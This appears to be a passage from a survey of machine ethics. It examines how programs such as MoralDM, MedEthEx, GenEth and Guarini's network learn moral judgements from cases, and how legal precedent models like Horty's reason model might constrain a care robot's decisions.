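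| What the program searched | Solved with seven stored cases | Needed a second search, all library sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Single cases | 75% | 35% of the time |
| Generalisations | 100% | 25% |
| Both | 100% | 25% |
| Every case, with SME | 100% | Not applicable |

With up to four stored cases, the method made no significant difference. With more, the search over single cases got worse. Blass and Forbus explain in their supplement that two searches cover almost all of four cases, but a memory of seven can include four misleading ones, and the program may use up its attempts on those before it reaches a good one. Searching generalisations did as well as comparing the dilemma with every case, without the exhaustive search.

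The evidence is weaker than p-values below 0.0001 suggest. Each method had just over 1,000 trials, but all of them reused the same eight dilemmas, so they are far from independent. With seven stored cases there were only eight trials, so 75% means six of them. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary. They left out their other dilemmas because the right answer was always to do nothing, which a program could get without understanding anything. The same problem may well affect many of the dilemmas in MoralDM's earlier tests.

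In this experiment, the program also gave either the right answer or no answer. It rejected any inference that contradicted a known fact about the new dilemma, including whether the harm served as a means.

### The two trolleys

The best-known pair of this kind concerns a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path. Many people accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the person.

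| Relation | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| THREATENS(trolley, the five) | Yes | Yes |
| CAUSES(act, the five survive) | Yes, by turning the trolley | Yes, by pushing the person |
| CAUSES(act, the one dies) | Yes | Yes |
| MEANS(harm to the one, saving the five) | No | Yes |

Suppose a program has stored the switch case with the verdict that turning the trolley is permissible, and the encoder has left out the last row. Every remaining relation matches. SME pairs turning with pushing, and the person on the track with the person on the bridge, and projects the verdict that pushing is permissible.

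Adding the last row only to the footbridge case does not block this inference, because SME can leave a fact with no counterpart in the stored case unmatched and still project the verdict. The stored case must also state that turning the trolley is permissible partly because the harm to the one person is *not* a means of saving the five. SME then projects this reason along with the verdict. The reason contradicts the program's facts about the footbridge, so a consistency check can reject the inference.

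Blass and Forbus built their solved cases this way, giving each the right choice and a list of reasons for it. The lists for the two bomb stories had the same form, except that the harm was listed as a means in one and as not a means in the other. Blass and Forbus write that their program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. They did not state the principle, but they supplied the distinction on which it depends. Their hand-written rules determined whether a harm was a means, and they also corrected some descriptions by hand, for example to specify that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus.

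An encoder could easily miss this relation because the usual wording doesn't state it. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, says that pushing the large person "will stop the trolley, saving five, but they will die". An encoder translating this phrase by phrase would write that pushing saves five and that pushing kills one, which is the same structure as the switch case. The "but" also makes the death sound like a side effect. Readers infer that the person's body stops the trolley.

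Even a careful encoder has to take a side in a philosophical dispute. Strictly speaking, the impact of the body, not the death, stops the trolley, and the five would be just as safe if the person survived. An encoder who reasons like this would write "no" in both columns, and the program would approve of pushing. Blass and Forbus also acknowledge that some findings seem to contradict the idea that people's judgements depend on the distinction between means and side effects. If something else matters too, such as the use of physical force, it needs its own row.

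### Wording and relations in language models

Language models take dilemmas as ordinary text, so nobody has to encode the relations. Researchers disagree about whether the models respond to the relations or to familiar wording. Gentner reports that GPT-3 did well on general analogy problems in 2023, but that in a 2024 study GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on similar problems that were not in their training data. Those models are old, and the problems were not moral ones.

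In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of actions and substantially changed their meaning by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. The 374 people in the final sample rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets, ten times each. The table shows the average ratings for five of the items before and after the change.

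| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescuing *an injured kitten from a tree* → *a tree from an injured kitten* | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
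| Copying a classmate's exam *answer sheet* → *notes* | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

On the original items, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded items, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points per item. The average change was 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments.

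These averages have exceptions. GPT-4o-mini reacted more strongly than people did to the change from exam answers to notes, so it didn't miss every small change. Some of the new sentences are odd enough to be mistaken for typing errors, although the instructions told both people and models that they weren't. Odd wording doesn't easily explain the result for the prisoners, because "rightfully convicted" is ordinary English and the model still gave the campaign nearly the highest score.

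Structure mapping would also have trouble with the kitten. If an encoder writes only RESCUES(person, kitten, tree) and RESCUES(person, tree, kitten), the two descriptions have the same relational structure, so SME can pair the kitten with the tree and carry the praise across. To tell the rescues apart, the program needs the information that a kitten can suffer and that this is the reason for rescuing it. GPT-4o-mini may instead have missed the difference because the wording was nearly the same.

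Schröder and colleagues tested models that were already well behind the best ones in 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A more recent study, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), classified models' explanations of their moral choices by stage of moral reasoning. The profiles were nearly identical across six morally distinct dilemmas and three types of prompt, much more uniform than people's reasoning. This could mean that models produce the same kind of justification whatever the case, but it is only indirect evidence about analogy, because a judge who appeals to human dignity in all six cases might still notice every relevant difference between them.

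A more direct test would give a model the verdict on throwing the bomb onto the patio and then ask about two new cases. One would reuse the restaurant, the bomb and the guests but turn the death into a means. The other would share almost no words with the first story but keep the death as a side effect. A model that matches cases by their wording would apply the verdict to the new restaurant case, while one that matches them by their relations would apply it to the unfamiliar story. The new stories would have to be original, because a model may otherwise repeat what people usually say about trolleys.

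## Should a machine replace its cases with a learned principle?

MoralDM searches its solved dilemmas every time it is given a new one. A designer could instead use the cases once, to learn a rule, and have the machine apply only that rule afterwards. When Mrs Adler refuses her tablet, the care robot would then score her refusal for harm, benefit and freedom of choice and apply the rule to the scores, rather than search for Mr Brandt's case.

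Two projects from 2006 built systems that learned from moral cases. One produced a principle short enough for a nurse to read, while the other produced a neural network, which stores what it has learned as the strengths of its internal connections.

### Duties as numbers

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, present MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers. They had earlier programmed hedonistic act utilitarianism but rejected it because it can permit killing one person to save several. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross's *prima facie duties*, obligations that a person should try to meet unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross offered only intuition for settling conflicts between duties, so Anderson and colleagues wanted to learn a method from cases on which ethicists agree.

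MedEthEx deals with a single kind of conflict. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each of these two actions gets a score for three duties:

- **Avoiding harm** runs from −2 (the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented) to +2 (it will probably prevent severe harm).
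- **Doing good** runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, for improvements in the patient's quality of life.
- **Respecting autonomy** is −1 for trying again. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes that the refusal is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

A fully autonomous refusal requires enough understanding, and enough freedom both from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain, irrational fears or the effects of medication.

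Three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, taking the verdicts from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their team. The numbers below are the scores for accepting minus the scores for trying again.

| The patient refuses | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Verdict |
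|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-held religious grounds | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about it | 0 | −2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | 2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | 0 | −4 | 2 | Try again |

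### From four cases to eighteen

The program learns by *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Swapping the two actions in each training case supplies the negative examples. The resulting principle has four clauses. Writing Δ for the first action's score minus the second's, the first action is preferable if at least one of these holds:

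1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δharm ≥ −1, Δgood ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δgood ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

Under the principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or lose a large benefit. The worker should accept every other refusal, including those in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous. The table shows the other nine cases, with the training cases in brackets.

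| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | Accept | Accept (virus) | Try again (facial growth) |
| Some harm | Try again* | Try again (chemotherapy) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again* | Try again | Try again |

These answers also match what the team considered correct in the 14 cases the program had not seen, but the answers to most of the 14 follow from an assumption that Anderson and colleagues call common sense. The assumption is that if an action is right in one case, it is also right in any case where each duty favours it at least as strongly. If the worker should respect a religious refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should respect every fully autonomous refusal with less at stake, which settles nine cases. The virus case settles two, the chemotherapy case four and the facial growth case one more.

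That makes 16, and only the two cases with an asterisk required a guess. The chemotherapy patient faced both harm and the loss of a benefit, so a clause that required both would have fitted the training cases just as well. The program left benefit out because its learning method is biased toward restricting as few duties as possible.

Anderson and colleagues say that the principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. The relevant comparison is between a refusal that risks some harm but no loss of benefit, where the program's answer is to try again, and one that risks some loss of benefit but no harm, where its answer is to accept. The first answer is a guess that happened to agree with the team's own judgement, so the support for Ross comes from that judgement and not from anything the program found in the four cases.

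Anderson and colleagues also argue that fixed weights for the duties can't capture such a principle. Two of the training cases support this. Let h, g and a be positive weights for harm, good and autonomy. Accepting the religious refusal requires 3a > 4h + 4g. Challenging the chemotherapy refusal requires 2h + 2g > 2a, so 3a < 3h + 3g, which contradicts the first condition. But the argument depends on the scale used to score the duties. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, the weights h = 1.1, g = 0.6 and a = 1 would reproduce all 18 answers.

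The hardest moral question reaches the program as an input. Mrs Adler is lucid and has a reason for refusing, so one nurse might enter her decision as fully autonomous, and MedEthEx would advise accepting it. Another nurse might notice that dizziness is an effect of medication, which the definition lists as an internal constraint. If she also thinks that a missed dose does some harm, the advice is to try again. Both nurses have applied the principle correctly. (Neither could ask about the porridge, because the program considers only accepting and trying again.)

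### Learning the features as well

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) no longer fix the duties and scales in advance. The program starts with no morally relevant features. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores how strongly each is present, and says which action is better. The program then infers duties to increase some features and reduce others. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must then name a feature that only one of the cases has or use a finer scale.

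The Andersons wanted a short statement of what matters and decided that case-based reasoning would not give them one. McLaren had used decided cases to define a principle, but the Andersons think no list of cases could be long enough to do this for a machine with many possible actions.

The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. Six cases and five features yielded a principle with five clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child and the car could steer her back, steering back is preferable under the lane clause and leaving her alone is preferable under the harm clause. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. If the program treats this as a tie, the car may do either.

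The learned principle would improve if an ethicist added the swerve as a seventh case, but somebody has to think of the swerve before a car faces that situation. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover all the possible interactions, and they claim consistency only for the training cases.

### The eldercare robot

Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* applies a GenEth principle to a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. Whenever the robot has to choose, it updates the scores of all its morally significant actions, sorts the actions by the principle and performs one of the highest-ranked. The moral ranking therefore determines the robot's goals, whereas Cointe and colleagues' trading agent used its moral rules to filter actions that already fit its desires or abilities.

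They illustrate this with an imagined day for a robot called ETHEL. It charges its batteries until visiting the residents becomes the better action. It reminds a man to take a drug that would make him more comfortable, but he is talking to someone and puts it off, and ETHEL accepts this. Later, a doctor indicates that the man will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. ETHEL reminds him again, and when he ignores the reminder, it tells a nurse.

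The principle for reminders has three clauses. Telling the nurse is preferable to not telling her if one of these holds:

- it does better on harm by at least 1
- it does better on benefit by at least 3
- it does worse on harm and autonomy by no more than 1 each, and on benefit by no more than 3.

Mrs Adler's first refusal would satisfy none of them, because no harm and only a small benefit are at stake. After several missed doses, the harm would satisfy the first of them.

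The reminder principle has no separate score for a fully autonomous refusal. MedEthEx would advise accepting the religious patient's decision, while a robot using the reminder principle would fetch a nurse. That may be reasonable, since the nurse can still respect his wishes, but the robot's scores count telling her as a loss of autonomy. When a machine learns a separate principle for each type of dilemma, a later principle can leave out a distinction that an earlier one relied on.

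The Andersons built a prototype on a Nao, the robot model that Chen and colleagues chose for pill sorting. The Andersons believe their prototype was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents a simulated and a physical version.

### The ethical Turing test

Anderson and Anderson adapted the Turing test to ethics. A machine passes their version if a significant number of its answers to dilemmas match those of ethicists. They gave five ethicists 28 questions about reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with GenEth's principles.

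One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 of the 28 questions, or 85% overall. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so much of the test measured whether outsiders shared the verdicts used to train the program. Each dilemma had only two possible actions, so random guessing would have matched about half the answers.

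Still, no majority of the ethicists opposed the program on any question, and on 17 questions all five agreed with it. They disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma from MedEthEx. Its designers had chosen that dilemma partly because they expected more agreement in medical ethics than elsewhere.

Anderson and Anderson think the score would rise if the questions brought out the ethically relevant features more clearly. It probably would, but the test would then measure less, because an ethicist who reads that a refusal is "not fully autonomous" and "will cause some harm" no longer has to judge either point. A robot on a ward has to make those judgments from what the patient says and does.

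More recent tests ask people to rate written advice. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), people recruited online preferred a language model's advice to a human's in 311 of 517 choices. Ethicists and clergy split 61 to 49, which was not a significant difference. A news item from the research society ISPR, *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), reports that readers who saw both kinds of advice could not tell them apart. Neither result shows whether the advice was right.

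### Guarini's network

Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini examined this suggestion in 2006 using a network that classified acts of killing and of letting someone die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences.

Guarini describes the design in a later paper. Each case is a series of phrases about Jack and Jill that specify who acts, whether that person kills the other or allows the other to die, and which of six motives and eight consequences apply. The network takes in one phrase at a time through 8 input units and processes it in 24 hidden units. Another 24 units keep a copy of the previous result, so each phrase can affect how the network processes the next. The output should be 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible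 one.

When Guarini gave the network a verdict only at the end of each case, it learned slowly, and some versions never learned. Training worked much better when he gave a verdict after every phrase. This complicates the idea that the network does without principles, because a trainer who marks "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible before any motive appears is teaching something close to a general presumption against killing.

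In later runs, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. When he plotted its internal representations of all 326, the permissible and impermissible cases separated clearly. He had trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible. It classified one such killing as impermissible, but in one respect its representation of that case was more like those of the permissible cases.

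A person who noticed this might reconsider one of the two verdicts. She could compare cases that differ only in whether the agent kills or lets die, and ask whether that difference justifies different verdicts. Guarini concluded in 2006 that a network can classify new cases plausibly without explicit rules, but that people need principles to question and revise the verdicts it learned from. A designer who provides no way to revise the original verdicts has to assume they were perfect.

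The principles he has in mind allow exceptions. Under a *contributory standard*, killing always counts against an action, but self-defence can outweigh it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, another of his papers, treats such standards as attempts to name the ways cases resemble each other, and requires them to be short and simple enough for a person to understand. MedEthEx's principle is short enough, but its first clause has no exceptions, since no amount of harm outweighs a fully autonomous refusal.

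### Correcting a mistake

Suppose Mrs Adler's nurse entered the patient's refusal as not fully autonomous, with some harm and no benefit at stake. MedEthEx advised trying again, but an ethicist later decided that this was wrong because Mrs Adler was right about the dizziness.

Somebody adds a dizzy patient's case to the case base with the new verdict. The program may then match the next dizzy patient to it, while patients with other complaints are mostly unaffected. But older cases with the opposite verdict remain, and the program may retrieve one of those instead.

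MedEthEx would have to learn its principle again, because the ethicist's case is one of the two guesses. Clause 3 would no longer fit, and a learner that restricts as few duties as possible would replace it with clauses that also change the other guess. The program would then advise accepting a confused patient's refusal even when it risks severe harm, as long as no benefit is at stake. Correcting one piece of advice would therefore change another that the ethicist may never have considered, but she could read the new clauses and object. Retraining a network may also change its other answers, and she could find out only by testing it again.

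### Unforeseen features and disagreement

Stored cases have an advantage if their descriptions contain more than anyone thought relevant at the time. If the care robot's records include the nurse's notes, a researcher might discover years later that patients who complained of dizziness were often taking too high a dose. MedEthEx keeps only scores for three duties, so the complaints would be lost. GenEth can add a feature when a new case requires it, but earlier cases then get a zero for that feature unless someone goes back and checks them. Guarini's network can't take in a motive unless its vocabulary has a phrase for it. A case base that records only two features, like Chen and colleagues', has the same weakness, so the advantage depends on how much detail the designers keep.

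Disagreement among trainers is harder to handle. A case base can store both verdicts and who gave each, though a program that retrieves only one of them will hide the dispute. A network trained on the same case with targets of 1 and −1 will tend towards an output near zero, which looks the same as uncertainty about an unfamiliar case. GenEth handles disagreement better because it requires the ethicists to specify whether they disagree about which features are present, how strongly they are present, or how much they matter.

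Anderson and Anderson would not let machines make decisions on questions where ethicists really disagree. They expect this to be a small restriction, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) are less confident that one principle can work everywhere, and cite evidence that ethical requirements vary even within a region. Their simulated eldercare robot has a moral character that its operators can adjust to suit the place where it works.

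### A principle that keeps its cases

The Andersons argue that a machine can learn a principle without losing the cases. Each clause of the principle can be traced to the cases that produced it, so a robot can justify an action by citing the clause and those cases. The Andersons call this *case-supported principle-based behavior*. For example, a nurse who doubts the clause about large benefits can look up the case of the man with the growth on his face and decide whether she agrees with his doctor.

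This gives people more to examine than either a bare rule or a network's output, but the cited case may not resemble the present one. When MedEthEx advises trying again with Mrs Adler, it relies on clause 3, which came from the chemotherapy patient's case. He was wrong about whether he had cancer and stood to lose months of life, whereas Mrs Adler is right that she is dizzy and stands to lose very little. A case-based program chooses a precedent for its similarity, but the learner linked these two patients only because nothing in its training distinguished them. Blass and Forbus's generalisations at least kept the relations between the people and events in the original stories, which MedEthEx's scores leave out.

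A designer could use the trace to find such weak spots. For any new situation, the program can check whether a training case settles it by the common-sense assumption or whether the clause has gone further than its cases. If a training case settles it, the program could apply the principle. Otherwise, it could ask a person and show her the full records of the nearest cases. MedEthEx would ask about 2 cases in 18, possibly including Mrs Adler's.

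## When must an agent follow a precedent?

The common-sense assumption behind MedEthEx amounts to a strict theory of precedent, in which an old verdict settles a new case only if every duty favours the same action at least as strongly as before. English and American judges follow earlier decisions in more cases than this theory requires, and they also have recognised ways of departing from them. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have tried to state exactly when a judge must follow an earlier decision. A few now apply their answers to machines that make moral choices.

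### Factors in HYPO and CATO

HYPO, the legal program that builds arguments for both parties, dealt with disputes over trade secrets. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, describe its *dimensions* as ranges of values that increasingly favour one party. For example, the more outsiders a company has told about its secret recipe, the better for a rival accused of stealing it. CATO, a later program for teaching law students to argue from cases, instead used *factors*, which are features that are either present or absent in a case and favour one outcome when present. One disclosure might not matter, but beyond some number, called the switching point, the factor "disclosures to outsiders" is present and favours the rival.

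Bench-Capon and Atkinson use an invented case to show how lawyers argue with factors. A company claims that it kept its information secret. It took security measures and disclosed the information to outsiders only under restrictions. In *Bryce*, a real precedent, a company that took security measures and told no outsiders won on the same issue.

1. **Cite.** The company argues that it took security measures, as the company in *Bryce* did, so it should win too.
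2. **Distinguish.** The rival replies that this company told outsiders. A difference helps the rival only if it weakens the company's case, either by adding a factor for the rival or by removing one that the company in *Bryce* had.
3. **Downplay.** The company answers that its restrictions cancel out the disclosures. If it had lacked a helpful factor from *Bryce*, it could have argued that another one made up for it.

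The rival can also look for a counterexample, a precedent in which a company with security measures lost. HYPO and CATO leave the user to decide who has the better argument.

Someone also has to identify the factors. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, acknowledge that judges rarely mention factors in this sense and that CATO's factors came partly from legal treatises. Studies found that CATO taught students effectively, but nobody had validated the approach against legal practice on a large scale.

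### Horty's reason model

In CATO, citing a precedent produces an argument that the other side may defeat. The philosopher John Horty wanted to know when a precedent forces a court's decision. His *reason model*, the subject of his book (Horty, 2025), requires each court to stay consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons before them.

In this model, a case has three parts: the facts X, which are the factors present; the outcome; and the reason R. The reason consists of some or all of the factors in X that favour the outcome, and represents the court's stated ground for its decision. If "A < B" means that the set of factors A has lower priority than the set B, the decision establishes that

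A < B whenever A contains only losing factors from X, and B contains all of R and only factors for the winning side.

When a court decides a case, it ranks its reason above every set of opposing factors in that case. Any set that contains the reason and adds more factors for the same side also ranks above them. A new decision is allowed if adding it to the case base does not rank two sets of factors each above the other.

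Suppose the care robot has to choose between respecting a patient's refusal of help and overriding it by ringing the nurse. Four factors matter:

- **h**, for overriding: serious harm is near.
- **c**, for overriding: the patient's competence is in doubt.
- **a**, for respecting: the refusal is informed.
- **t**, for respecting: a delay is tolerable.

The only precedent concerns Mr Castell, a diabetic whose blood sugar was falling fast. He told the robot not to ring anyone. He could explain the danger, but he thought it was 1987. The facts were {h, c, a}, and the nurse in charge decided to override his instruction for the reason {h}. Her decision ranks {h} and {h, c} above {a}.

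Some months later Mrs Adler has chest pains. She is lucid, understands the danger and tells the robot not to ring, so the facts are {h, a}. To respect her refusal, the robot would have to give {a} as its reason, since no other factor favours respecting it. That would rank {a} above {h} and contradict the nurse's decision, so the robot must ring.

If the nurse is due in ten minutes, a delay is tolerable and the facts are {h, a, t}. The robot still can't respect the refusal for the reason {a}, but it may do so for the reason {t} or {a, t}, because no earlier decision has ranked {h} above either set. This is *distinguishing*, declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way. The precedent also allows the robot to ring.

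In the *result model*, the reason is all the factors that favour the winning side. Mr Castell's case then establishes only that {h, c} outranks {a}, so the robot is free to respect Mrs Adler's refusal.

| Facts | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| {h, c, a} | Must override | Must override |
| {h, a} | Must override | May do either |
| {h, a, t} | May do either, but needs t in its reason to respect the refusal | May do either |

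*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the result model as *a fortiori*. A precedent binds when the new case has all the precedent's factors for its outcome and no additional factors against it. MedEthEx's common-sense assumption applies the same idea to scores.

The nurse mentioned only the harm when she overrode Mr Castell, so her decision also covers lucid patients, even though many people would think that his confusion helped to justify it. MedEthEx, by contrast, would accept a fully autonomous refusal from Mrs Adler whatever the danger.

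Lawyers often think of a precedent as a rule, which here would be "if serious harm is near, override". In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. In one, later courts may narrow an old rule as long as it still gives the right result in the old cases. When the robot respects the refusal in {h, a, t}, it narrows the rule to "if serious harm is near and no delay is tolerable, override", which still gives the same result in Mr Castell's case. Horty prefers to think of courts as ranking reasons for a whole society rather than writing and amending rules.

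### Building a machine's norms case by case

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that a machine could acquire its norms in this way. A programmer who writes norms by hand has to foresee every exception. Machine learning avoids that work, but its main drawback is that nobody can tell exactly which norms a trained system has learned, as Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) note in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, citing Canavotto and Horty. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes the alternative as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and discusses a robot childminder as one application.

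The care robot could acquire its norms by checking each conflict against its case base. If the precedents allow only one outcome, it acts accordingly. Otherwise it asks someone with authority for a decision and a reason, checks that they don't contradict any earlier ranking, and stores them. Different nurses can contribute without having to compare harm and autonomy in general.

The four factors can conflict in nine ways, with at least one factor on each side. Mr Castell's case settles two of these conflicts, {h, c, a} and {h, a}. Suppose a nurse then decides {h, a, t} in favour of respecting the refusal, with {t} as the reason. The table shows what the robot must do after both decisions.

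| | Informed refusal (a) | Delay tolerable (t) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm near (h) | Must override | Must respect | Must respect (decided) |
| Competence in doubt (c) | Open | Open | Open |
| Both | Must override (decided) | Open | Open |

The result for {h, t} is worrying. This patient has not given an informed refusal, perhaps because nobody has explained the danger to her, but the robot must respect what she said. The nurse probably didn't intend this. If the nurse had given {a, t} as her reason, the case would still be open and the robot would have asked. Horty and Bench-Capon point out more generally that a court can constrain later decisions less by including more factors in its reason. Before a machine that learns this way stores a decision, it should probably show people which other cases their stated reason would settle.

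Precedent partly constrains even the open cases. If harm is near, competence is in doubt and a delay is tolerable, the robot may override the refusal, but harm cannot be its only reason.

The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors on each side would produce 1,046,529 conflicts, and although one decision can settle many of them, a new robot would have to ask often. The designer could use fewer factors to reduce the questions, but the robot would then treat more patients alike despite differences that matter. More factors also give an agent more ways to distinguish a precedent it would prefer not to follow.

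Alcaraz and colleagues use a different method to learn from decided cases, in which each reason has a direction and a numerical weight. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies and selects candidate weights to find ones that reproduce the known verdicts. An action is obligatory if the reasons for it outweigh those against it, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional if the two sides weigh the same. Other considerations can raise, lower or cancel a reason's weight.

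Such weights give an answer in every new case with the same reasons, even when the old verdicts do not settle it. The verdict on Mr Castell requires only that h and c together outweigh a. Weights of 3 for h, 1 for c and 2 for a satisfy this, and so do weights of 1, 3 and 2. But in Mrs Adler's case, {h, a}, the first set favours ringing the nurse and the second favours respecting the refusal. Horty's model gets a definite answer from the same precedent because the nurse also stated her reason. If she hadn't, the robot could treat the case as open and ask.

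The Vienna science fund WWTF supports a project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that combines this approach with existing codes. Its aims include translating large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and deriving complex norms from simple decisions.

### Factors in degrees and precedents in conflict

Competence and harm come in degrees. *Modifying the reason model* reports that when Horty extended the reason model to dimensions, which can represent these degrees, it became equivalent to the result model.

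Suppose the care robot rates doubts about a patient's competence from 0 to 10, with Mr Castell at 7 and Mrs Adler at 1. When these doubts were a factor, c, they were present in his case and missing from hers, and a missing factor is no reason to respect a refusal. On the scale, her score of 1 is a reason to respect her refusal that did not apply to Mr Castell, so the robot can cite it and depart from the precedent. It can do the same whenever a new case is even slightly weaker on any dimension, so a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong on all of them.

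Horty responded by changing the model, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, prefer to handle degrees earlier, when someone decides which factors are present. They distinguish three uses of precedents: dividing a case into issues, deciding whether the facts amount to a factor, and ranking the factors on each side of an issue. For the care robot, one precedent might establish that a patient who gets the year wrong counts as someone whose competence is in doubt, and another how much that matters. The robot can then use the original reason model for the second question, but it treats a patient just above the switching point the same as one far above it.

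Real case bases also contain contradictions. Two nurses may already have decided {h, a} in opposite ways. Every new decision would then fail the original test, because the old contradiction would remain whatever the robot did. A generalised version of the model requires only that a decision add no *new* contradiction. Under this version, the nurses' disagreement leaves the robot free to decide {h, a} either way, but other precedents still bind it. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) adds a method for explaining the generalised model's results through arguments. Such methods previously existed only for consistent precedents.

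### Two judges and a fox

When precedents leave a case open, the reason model does not indicate which outcome to choose. Judges then usually appeal to the purpose or social value that a decision would serve. *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2006) represents such appeals with BDI agents and reconstructs both sides of a famous American case.

In *Pierson v. Post*, decided in New York in 1805, Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across a deserted beach. Pierson saw this, killed the fox and carried it off, and Post sued him. The majority found for Pierson because merely chasing a wild animal does not make it yours. Judge Tompkins, who wrote their opinion, wanted a clear rule and feared that protecting hunters in pursuit would become "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". He distinguished an earlier English case, in which a neighbour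 had frightened away a man's ducks, because that man had lost income and the ducks were on his own land. Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that foxes were a pest and the law should encourage people to hunt them.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon extend the standard BDI agent by linking each desire to a value, the reason the agent wants it. An agent can then argue for an action by describing the present situation, the situation the action would produce, the goal this would achieve, and the value the goal serves.

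In a legal case, the action is to decide for one party. Tompkins's argument might be that Post had only chased the fox, so the court should decide for Pierson to make clear when people own an animal, which promotes legal certainty. Livingston's might be that the court should decide for Post so that hunters keep killing foxes, which promotes a useful activity.

Other agents can attack each part of such an argument, and their beliefs, desires and values determine which attacks they can make. An agent might doubt that the circumstances are as described, that the action will have the stated result, or that the goal promotes the value. It might know of another way to reach the goal or of a side effect that harms the same value, or it might reject the value altogether. Tompkins points to a bad side effect when he says that deciding for Post would lead to quarrels.

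The agents' arguments and the attacks between them form a graph. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacking argument, so two audiences can accept different arguments from the same graph. A judge who ranks certainty highest can reach Tompkins's conclusion, and one who ranks the killing of foxes highest can reach Livingston's, even if they agree on all the facts.

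The reconstruction led Atkinson and Bench-Capon to separate three levels of reasoning: about facts, about how concepts such as possession apply to them, and about what should follow. Each level supplies premises for the next. Separating them helps show where people disagree. Two people may agree that Post was close behind the fox but disagree about whether that counts as possessing it, or agree that he didn't possess it but disagree about whether he deserved compensation.

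Atkinson and Bench-Capon knew both opinions when they gave the agents their beliefs and values. Their reconstruction therefore shows that BDI agents can represent a legal disagreement, but not that the agents would have found these arguments on their own. It also doesn't establish which ranking of values is right.

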